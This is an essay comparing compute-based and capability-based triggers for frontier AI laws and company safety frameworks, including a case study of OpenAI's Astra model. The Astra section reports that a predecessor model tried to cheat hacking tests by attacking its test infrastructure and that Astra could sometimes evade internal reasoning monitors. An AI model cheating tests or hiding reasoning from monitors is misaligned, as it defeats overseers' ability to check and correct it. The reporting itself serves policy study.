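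California's SB 53 counts more compute than Heim and Koessler advise. They would count only pre-training, the first large run in which a model learns from broad data. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to that total and rarely more than 14%, and measuring again after every adjustment would be a nuisance. SB 53's broader total has aged better because it includes reinforcement learning, which has since become more important relative to pre-training. Brundage and colleagues note this shift in explaining how an early proxy can go wrong. The broader total probably doesn't catch a startup that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it with little compute, since the startup itself must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold.

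New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amendment, which the governor signed in March 2026, replaced these thresholds with California's two. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

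Some differences remain in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A large developer must file a statement identifying its main owners before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and it must pay a share of the regulator's costs. The Act exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. That exemption is also a categorical rule, and a purer one than the compute threshold, because the Act can apply to a company's model but not to an identical one at a university.

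Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the other two laws in most respects, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Unlike them, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the threshold for this duty as $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The first audits are due from January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this as an Illinois advance on California.

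An annual audit is a heavier duty than publishing a document, and a company may have to undergo one even if its models are harmless. The audit still fits the idea of a first filter fairly well, because the auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls for compliance, and no company has to withhold a model because of its compute and revenue alone.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, similarly describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The report lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California faces as implementation begins.

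By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Act tells the department to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These are three of the advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute. A test of a model's capabilities would do badly on all three, so the review seems much more likely to change the compute threshold than to replace compute.

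### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed making the company the main target of regulation. Whether a company had duties would depend on features of its business, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Both later co-authored Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing, which gives several reasons for looking at the whole company, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

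A model can do harm without reaching a customer, for example if someone steals it or if it misbehaves while working inside the company. The risk depends partly on the company's security and on how its managers make decisions, and tests of the model reveal little about either. Developers also adjust models after release and alter the software around them, so an accurate finding about one version can become misleading within days or weeks.

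Another advantage of a threshold on total spending is that it covers every use of computing, including inference, which a threshold on training compute leaves out. This holds however the developer divides the money.

The obvious objection to triggers based on company size is that a small firm can build a dangerous model. A startup can raise $70 million for a training run long before it has any customers, so a revenue threshold would miss it. A spending threshold would catch it if set low enough, because the startup spends money before it earns any, but a threshold of $1 billion a year would still be too high.

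Specialised models can be cheaper still. Researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, MegaSyn produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known toxic agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. No plausible threshold for revenue, spending or general training compute would cover such a tool.

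California's legislature accepted this point in SB 53's findings. It wrote that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The objection is strongest against using company size as the *only* trigger. A duty to protect model weights or to give worried staff somewhere to report can sensibly attach to the company, since companies do these things. But a company's size is at best a weak clue to whether it has built the first model that can help someone build a weapon.

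### How many models fixed lines will capture

A fixed compute threshold also captures more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first projected the total computing power in use for AI, with a median growth rate of about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute between large and small models following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times to get a range.

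The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns of figures are running totals at the end of each year. The last column counts only that year's new models within a factor of ten of the largest model so far.

| Year | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | New models near the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
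| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning cite April 2025 counts of about 30 public models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. These fit the forecast well. Its median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26, so steady growth towards its 2025 figures would give about 29 and two by mid-April. However, a few months of evidence is little help in judging the forecast for 2028.

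The forecasters also ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast. It is weaker evidence than that suggests, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years tested, and because some intervals were very wide. For models above 10^23 operations in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128.

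Some of the models in the forecast will never be available in Europe or the United States, which makes the figures too high for any one law, but the underlying database includes only notable models, which makes them too low. The number of models also differs from the number of companies with duties. Eighty-one models might come from a couple of dozen companies, not all of them above the revenue threshold, and under SB 53 a large developer writes one safety framework however many models it has. The number of reports the regulator has to read would grow faster than the number of companies, because each new model needs its own transparency report.

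To keep the number of covered models steady, a regulator could set the threshold relative to the largest model so far. If the largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and the rule covers everything within a factor of ten, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If somebody then trains a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and many previously covered models drop out. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, such a rule would capture about 15 new models every year, whereas the medians for a fixed threshold of 10^26 imply about 7 new models in 2025 and 34 in 2028.

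A relative line still gives developers most of the advance notice that made compute attractive. A rival's training run can raise the line but can't lower it, because the largest model so far can only get larger. A developer who starts a run below the line will therefore finish below it. At worst, a developer prepares for duties that no longer apply by the time the model is ready. Developers could find it harder to know where the line is, because many companies don't publish how much compute they used.

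The more serious difficulty is that a model does not become safer when somebody else trains a bigger one. If models trained with 10^26 operations can help a novice make a weapon, they can still do so after the threshold rises to 10^27. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice of threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. For weapons and cyberattacks, the risk comes mostly from absolute compute, although defences may improve by the time the threshold rises.

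Transformer's proposal handles this better. Frontier models have tended to arrive in waves of similar compute and ability, so a regulator could set the threshold just above the current wave, require tests of the next wave, and raise the threshold only if the tests find nothing dangerous. If they find a danger, the threshold stays where it is and the number of models above it keeps growing, so the regulator has to hire more staff.

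## The case for functional triggers that test for one dangerous ability

Supporters of functional triggers want duties to depend on whether a model has a dangerous ability, regardless of how much computing went into it. A developer that taught a small model to find and exploit software flaws would then have to meet every duty, while the developer of a very large weather model would have none.

Developers were making this argument by 2024. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. It warned that if lawmakers get the balance wrong, either real risks will go unaddressed or regulators will have more models to examine closely than they can handle.

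Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, had a different complaint in June 2026, that regulators got FLOP counts instead of usable release standards. A developer can learn from an operation count that it has duties, but not what is wrong with the model or what would make it fit to release. If the danger is help with hacking, the developer can train the model to refuse such requests, watch for users who bypass the refusals, and guard the model's weights (the learned values needed to run a copy). A rule with a functional trigger identifies the danger, so it can also specify the safeguards, which would be an advantage even if compute predicted danger perfectly.

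### From a threat to a safeguard

The "High" level for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how a company builds such a trigger. OpenAI starts from the threat that terrorists without state backing will attack more often using known agents, then describes an ability that would make this more likely. A model reaches High if it gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide.

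Nobody can test that directly by letting novices try, so experts write questions covering five stages of the process, and testers also check how well the model works with relevant tools. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, the leaders who recommend a finding. The company's top leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the plausible ways severe harm could occur and match each one with a safeguard. For each safeguard, they also choose how to measure it and set a pass mark.

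Because the description of the dangerous ability is separate from the tests for it, testers can replace an outdated test without changing the threshold. They need to do this fairly often. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) rejected one well-known hacking benchmark as a measure of risk because the best models already scored about 93% on it.

The weakness of this design is that it covers only the dangers on the list. OpenAI puts a danger on its main list if the harm is plausible, severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), impossible with older tools, either immediate or beyond remedy, and measurable. In 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list for further research. One reason was that a bomb-maker still needs fissile material, which is very hard to get. Another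 was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which makes the danger harder to test for but no smaller. A compute threshold doesn't have this gap, because it applies whether or not anyone has thought of the danger.

### OpenAI's levels beside Google DeepMind's

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table shows them as worded in September 2025, beside OpenAI's two levels as worded in April 2025. DeepMind's weapons level also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's covers chemical ones.

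| | Cyberattacks | Biological and similar weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, High** | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| **OpenAI, Critical** | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the making without human help |
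| **DeepMind, Critical Capability Level** | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Despite their name, DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. Anterola and colleagues find that, for cyberattacks, High and DeepMind's level describe roughly the same harm, and DeepMind has no equivalent of Critical. OpenAI also has levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research.

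OpenAI's wording may soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. On 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from research to public release. In 2025 the company had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level during the rewrite.

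OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. A model that can automate break-ins at reasonably well-defended companies meets OpenAI's High level as soon as testers see it do this. Whether it meets DeepMind's threshold also depends on facts about the world, such as how many criminals would use it and how quickly their victims would recover. If attackers could do nearly as much with ordinary software, the added harm might be small.

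Anterola and colleagues conclude from the thresholds' wording that a model can meet OpenAI's High level without yet meeting DeepMind's threshold. They give no example of a model that has done so. The inference looks right, though the gap may be narrow, since they also think the two thresholds are aimed at about the same harm.

DeepMind's wording is closer to what people care about but harder to apply, because a tester can observe whether a model breaks into a network but not how it will affect next year's crime rate. OpenAI's wording for biology falls somewhere in between. It concerns a person's success with the model's help, so testing it requires a comparison with the same person working without the model.

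Companies can reach different verdicts even when their thresholds are worded similarly. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence, while DeepMind found in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached DeepMind's corresponding level. The models, the tests, or the companies' caution may have differed, and an outsider who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which.

### Astra, step by step

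OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyberattacks. In early August 2026, a few days of tests on Astra pointed to a large advance. On 6 August the company concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level, and published this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

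OpenAI moved tests of Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and encrypted its weights more strongly. It set up monitors to read the model's reasoning wherever it used tools, and had staff ready to interrupt dangerous activity. On 18 August, a significant number of the paused jobs had still not met the new requirements. The company held back its largest reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

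Whether this satisfied the policy depends on how the policy is read. Read strictly, OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical required it to stop everything until the new standard was written. OpenAI could answer that on 7 August it had found only that it couldn't rule out Critical, and that a model in that position needs stronger protection during development, which Astra got. Both readings fit the text fairly well, which is uncomfortable in a rule meant for the most dangerous models.

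OpenAI also compared Astra with Sol on a private benchmark, which it built for the final rating from flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better with far less output. It found two flaws that nobody had reported, so memory cannot be the main explanation for its skill.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical description, which refers to "many" well-defended systems. The expert trials that the company described covered two, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether a model able to defeat these two could defeat many others, because no preset score settled the question. Its conclusion went against its commercial interest, bringing delay and heavy monitoring costs, so it is more believable than a finding that Astra was safe would have been.

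An outside check would have helped. OpenAI had said in August that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but its announcement of the rating includes no results from such tests.

The decision to release Astra on 3 September depended on safeguards against malicious users and against harmful actions that the model takes on its own. To test the safeguards against malicious users, OpenAI used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. To test for harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting where the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

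Both results are large improvements, but it is hard to say whether they are enough. The announcement gives no pass mark for the jailbreak test, although the framework calls for one for each safeguard. Other layers, such as monitoring, should stop some of the 8.5% of requests that got through. But OpenAI reported on release that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to. So the trigger forced OpenAI to build and test safeguards, but let the company decide when they were good enough.

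The safeguards also hindered legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that false alarms could interrupt work unrelated to security, and that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from using Astra to repair their own systems. Functional triggers place the burden on the dangerous ability, so they also affect defenders who want to use it.

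### Translating thresholds into expected harm

With one company measuring ability and another measuring harm, outsiders can't easily compare their thresholds. Anterola and colleagues propose converting both into expected harm. For each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, so the model has added $40 million. An evaluator repeats this calculation for every type of attack and adds up the differences.

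The last step multiplies the figure by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if the general public can use the model through the developer's own servers, and less than 1 if only vetted customers can. It can be more than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then copy the model and strip out its protections. If vetting cuts the exposure to a tenth, the $40 million becomes $4 million. The wording of OpenAI's and DeepMind's thresholds omits this factor, though Astra's restricted release shows that it matters a great deal in practice.

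Anterola and colleagues apply the method to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model this capable would add about $67.9 billion a year. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added damage below $1 billion, a figure they take from the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

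The dollar figures are weak evidence, as the paper admits, because most of the inputs apart from the starting total are the authors' own assumptions. The calculation also sets the benefit to defenders at zero, although a model that finds flaws helps people fix them. About $49.7 billion of the harm comes from everyday crime such as phishing, where defenders already use AI heavily. Even if defensive AI cancelled all of that, $18.25 billion would remain, so the public release would still be far above the threshold.

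But the threshold is very low. California's figure is for damage from a single incident, while the paper's is a worldwide annual total, and $1 billion is only 0.2% of the paper's starting figure of $500 billion. Almost any widely used tool that made online crime slightly easier would cross it. The formula is more useful for showing which facts a company would have to establish, such as how often banned users get back in, than for deciding whether to release a model.

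The proposed minimum threshold for all companies is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network rather than on dollar amounts. Every model gets the same computing budget and a fixed set of tools. A model that completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero would need stronger safeguards. No model before 2026 had completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, did so in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards under its policy. Mythos Preview, the stronger model, triggered no formal duty because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, though Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily. Under a shared threshold, both models would have triggered safeguards.

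The proposal's safeguard against a single lucky run deciding the result needs fixing. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval (a range of plausible success rates) to be above zero. But the proposal uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so a single run can still decide the result. For 1 success in 10, the lower end is about 0.25%. To require more evidence, the rule would have to specify a rate above zero that the lower end must exceed.

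### Why biology has no number yet

For biology, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula, with casualties in place of dollars, but conclude that the evidence is too limited to support a numerical threshold. An attacker has to complete a series of stages, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Language models mostly help with the stages that depend on information. The later stages depend more on materials and hands-on skill, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the most consequential of them.

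While the physical stages remain very hard, even a lot of help with information may raise the overall chance of success only slightly in absolute terms, but it can still multiply the expected harm. Suppose the chance of getting through the information stages rises from 30% to 90%, and the chance of getting through everything else stays at 1%. The overall chance rises from 0.3% to 0.9%, which triples the expected harm. That increase matters if a success could kill a great many people.

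The chain can also lead evaluators to underestimate risk, because at some stages an attacker has more than one route and needs only one to work. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. An evaluator who considered only one route would underestimate the risk by nearly half.

A functional trigger for biology therefore has to rely on a verbal description and expert judgement for now, as OpenAI's and DeepMind's do. Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold for biological weapons.

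### Companies grade themselves

All of this evidence is hard to trust because OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, designed most of the tests, interpreted the results and approved its own safeguards. The company may have been honest, but outsiders have good reason not to accept its assessment without an independent check.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine had capability thresholds, but each reflected its company's own approach to managing risk. Anterola and colleagues describe the thresholds as ad hoc, with little justification, and note that companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't check. They fear a race to the bottom, in which a company with a weak threshold puts pressure on stricter rivals to relax theirs.

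Companies can also change the rules. After OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium risk". The framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival's release happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

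The graders may also lack independence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026, only days before the first Astra announcement. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The newspaper and OpenAI agree that separate leaders handle the separate dangers. The dispute shows how little outsiders know about who makes these ratings, though it does not show that the Astra rating was wrong.

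These complaints are about who writes and applies the threshold, and a legislature could do both without going back to counting operations. SB 53 leaves both to the companies. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but it sets no minimum for the thresholds in that framework, so a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. Outside testing is mostly voluntary. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that testing with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its American counterpart led to concrete improvements, but OpenAI's framework lets the company decide when a model warrants such testing.

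Even if a regulator wrote its own thresholds, it would depend on developers for access to models and for much of the expertise needed to test them. It would need less of both to check how much compute was used to train a model. Self-grading by developers is therefore a stronger objection to functional triggers than to compute thresholds, although functional triggers don't require it. Outside tests reduce the problem if they happen before release and the developer can't refuse them.

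OpenAI now accepts part of the objection. Six days after Astra's release, its head of global affairs conceded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities, with common tests and independent assessment.

Yet he would apply it only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and not to startups or small developers far from the frontier. Limiting the law by a company's resources is a categorical test. A regulator can't test every model in depth, which is a practical reason to include such a limit. But a small developer whose narrow model turned out to be dangerous would fall outside the law, and catching models like that was one of the main reasons for preferring a functional trigger.

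## The case for combining them through presumption, rebuttal and designation

A regulator that can't test every model in depth can still take ability into account by starting with a compute threshold and correcting its mistakes. This design keeps Heim and Koessler's two stages, in which compute determines who must test and the test results determine the safeguards, and adds two corrections. A developer can try to show that its model doesn't belong above the threshold (rebuttal), which would remove obligations that were triggered needlessly. The regulator can also bring in a model from below the threshold (designation) if the threshold missed a model capable enough to warrant obligations.

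The EU AI Act is the main example. California's SB 53 has a compute line but neither correction.

### How the Act classifies a model

Article 51 of the Act applies to general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Such a model counts as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

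When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it weighs the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, data and training compute, input and output types, benchmark results, autonomy and the tools it can use. The criteria also include reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, so a popular model of modest ability could qualify.

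The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the bar for "high-impact" should rise as models improve, but the compute threshold is fixed. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations was close to the frontier in 2023 and is far behind it now. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, of which only about 15 would be within a factor of ten of the largest. If compute roughly tracks ability, about half of the new models presumed to be high-impact might have grounds for rebuttal, although under the Act rebuttal should succeed only "exceptionally".

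A relative standard can also exempt a dangerous model. The Act treats systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, without showing that the model can't help somebody make a weapon. At this stage the Act tests general ability, much as a composite benchmark index does, and tests for particular dangers come later.

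### What counts towards 10^25

The guidelines tell developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model | Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
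| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the engineers something |

Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training, 1 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and 1.5 × 10^24 on generating private training examples, of which it keeps a tenth. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the operations spent on discarded examples didn't count, the total would be 9.15 × 10^24, just under it.

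The parent-model exclusion matters more. A small model can learn a good deal from a large model's answers (a technique called distillation), but none of the large model's training compute is added to the small model's count. Some capable models will therefore fall below the threshold even when everyone counts correctly.

Estimates may be off by 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may really have used 1.17 × 10^25.

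### Tiers and forecasts in the Code of Practice

The Act attaches the same duties, including evaluation and protection from theft, to every model it classifies as having systemic risk. It does not specify how strong the safeguards must be.

A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, fills in much of this. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires a company that signs to define risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the company's model has not yet reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require. These tiers are the functional half of the design, and they closely resemble the companies' own capability thresholds.

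Under the Code, signatories also estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached, and give their assumptions and uncertainties. A company that sees a 60% chance of reaching its next cyber tier within nine months, for example, would know to start on stronger security now. This recovers some of the advance notice that makes compute thresholds attractive, though such forecasts are less reliable than an operation count made before training, which is seldom wrong by much.

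Companies still write their own tiers, so the problem of self-grading returns, but their own assessment is no longer final. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code doesn't create a presumption of compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only formal European standards do, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

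### Three models and who has to prove what

Imagine three models called Heron, Wren and Magpie.

Heron is a large but weak model. Its developer plans to use 2 × 10^25 operations to train it, many of them on mediocre data in small European languages. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which will normally be before training starts. It may submit arguments against the classification with the notice. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the guidelines require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

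Before training, the developer has only forecasts of how Heron will score. Afterwards it has real results, which the European Commission says in its answers to common questions that it may consider. But the duties apply as soon as Heron meets the condition, and filing arguments doesn't suspend them. If the developer wins, the duties end on the day it hears the decision. Training Heron to refuse dangerous requests won't help the developer's case, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

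Wren is dangerous even though it falls below the threshold of 10^25 operations. It is a general chat and coding model, trained with 4 × 10^24 operations on very good data, and it is excellent at finding software flaws. Read literally, Article 51 covers Wren if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, because the compute threshold only creates a presumption. In practice, the Commission has not used that part of the article. It tells developers of models below 10^25 that they needn't notify it or meet the safety duties unless it designates their model.

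So the burden in Wren's case is on the Commission, which must first find out that the model exists and is dangerous. It might learn this from an alert by the scientific panel, a whistleblower or a complaint from a company that builds on Wren. Wren's developer has no safety duties under this part of the Act until it learns of the designation, by which time Wren may have been on sale for months. The burden then shifts to the developer, which can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

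Hacking skill alone might not be enough for designation, which requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission could make a reasonable case from Annex XIII, which covers autonomy and use of tools. It could not designate a drug-discovery tool like MegaSyn, because MegaSyn is not a general-purpose model. Designation therefore does not close the gap that most worries people about narrow biological tools.

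A startup makes Magpie by downloading an open model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and training it further. Under the guidelines, the startup normally becomes responsible for Magpie as a new model if the further training uses more than a third of the original compute, here 10^25 operations. If the startup can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Above the cutoff, the Commission presumes that Magpie has high-impact capabilities, and the startup is in the same position as Heron's developer.

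But suppose the startup uses only 3 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the original, to remove the model's refusals and train it on attack code. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the law firm has seen fine-tuning on modest amounts of data materially change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. The Commission could still pursue the startup, but it would presumably have to prove the change itself.

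The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. Given Heim and Koessler's finding that fine-tuning rarely added more than 14%, the rule will apply to almost nobody for now. The argument for it is that it is designed for a time when people modify models with much more compute.

When a company modifies its own model, however, the Commission treats every version descended from the same large pre-training run as one model. This saves companies from reclassifying each update. But models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a much stronger version released today could also benefit from the delay if it comes from the same run as one of those models.

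### Scoring general ability directly

Article 51 allows the Commission to add benchmarks to the compute threshold. If it did, Wren's developer would have to check its own model instead of waiting for the Commission to find it. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published outside experts' proposals for such measurements in October 2025.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into one score. The researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns to a common scale. They then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this sum is a fair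 measure of general ability.

They tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). To get a model's score, they multiply each benchmark result (a fraction between 0 and 1) by a weight, add up the four products and subtract 5.25. The weights are 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

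The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. An illustrative example uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the reference. Its results were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give a combined score of about 0.98 (0.99 before rounding the weights). To save money, a developer would run the tests in stages and stop early if the model did badly, for instance if it scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro.

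Such tests are cheap to run, and most developers run them anyway. The ranking also held up fairly well when the researchers left out any one benchmark. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, so about 96% of pairs of models kept their order. This is less reassuring for models right at the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have closed the gap with 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond, or about three of the test's 198 questions.

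Some of the data are plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. Its 50% on MMLU-Pro would have ended the testing at the first stage. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on the hard mathematics, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. This error may come from the statistical method that filled in a few missing results. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with known failures, so these errors don't invalidate the method, but they show that a composite score needs the same careful elicitation as any other test of ability.

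Even perfect data would leave other problems. The first component captured 69% of the variation between models, and a model's unusual strengths are likely to be in the other 31%. The trial also left out the two proposed benchmarks for agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), although Wren's hacking would depend on that kind of work. Good tests also soon become too easy. One model in the trial already scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on the mathematics test, which is why the proposal calls for new benchmarks and thresholds every six months.

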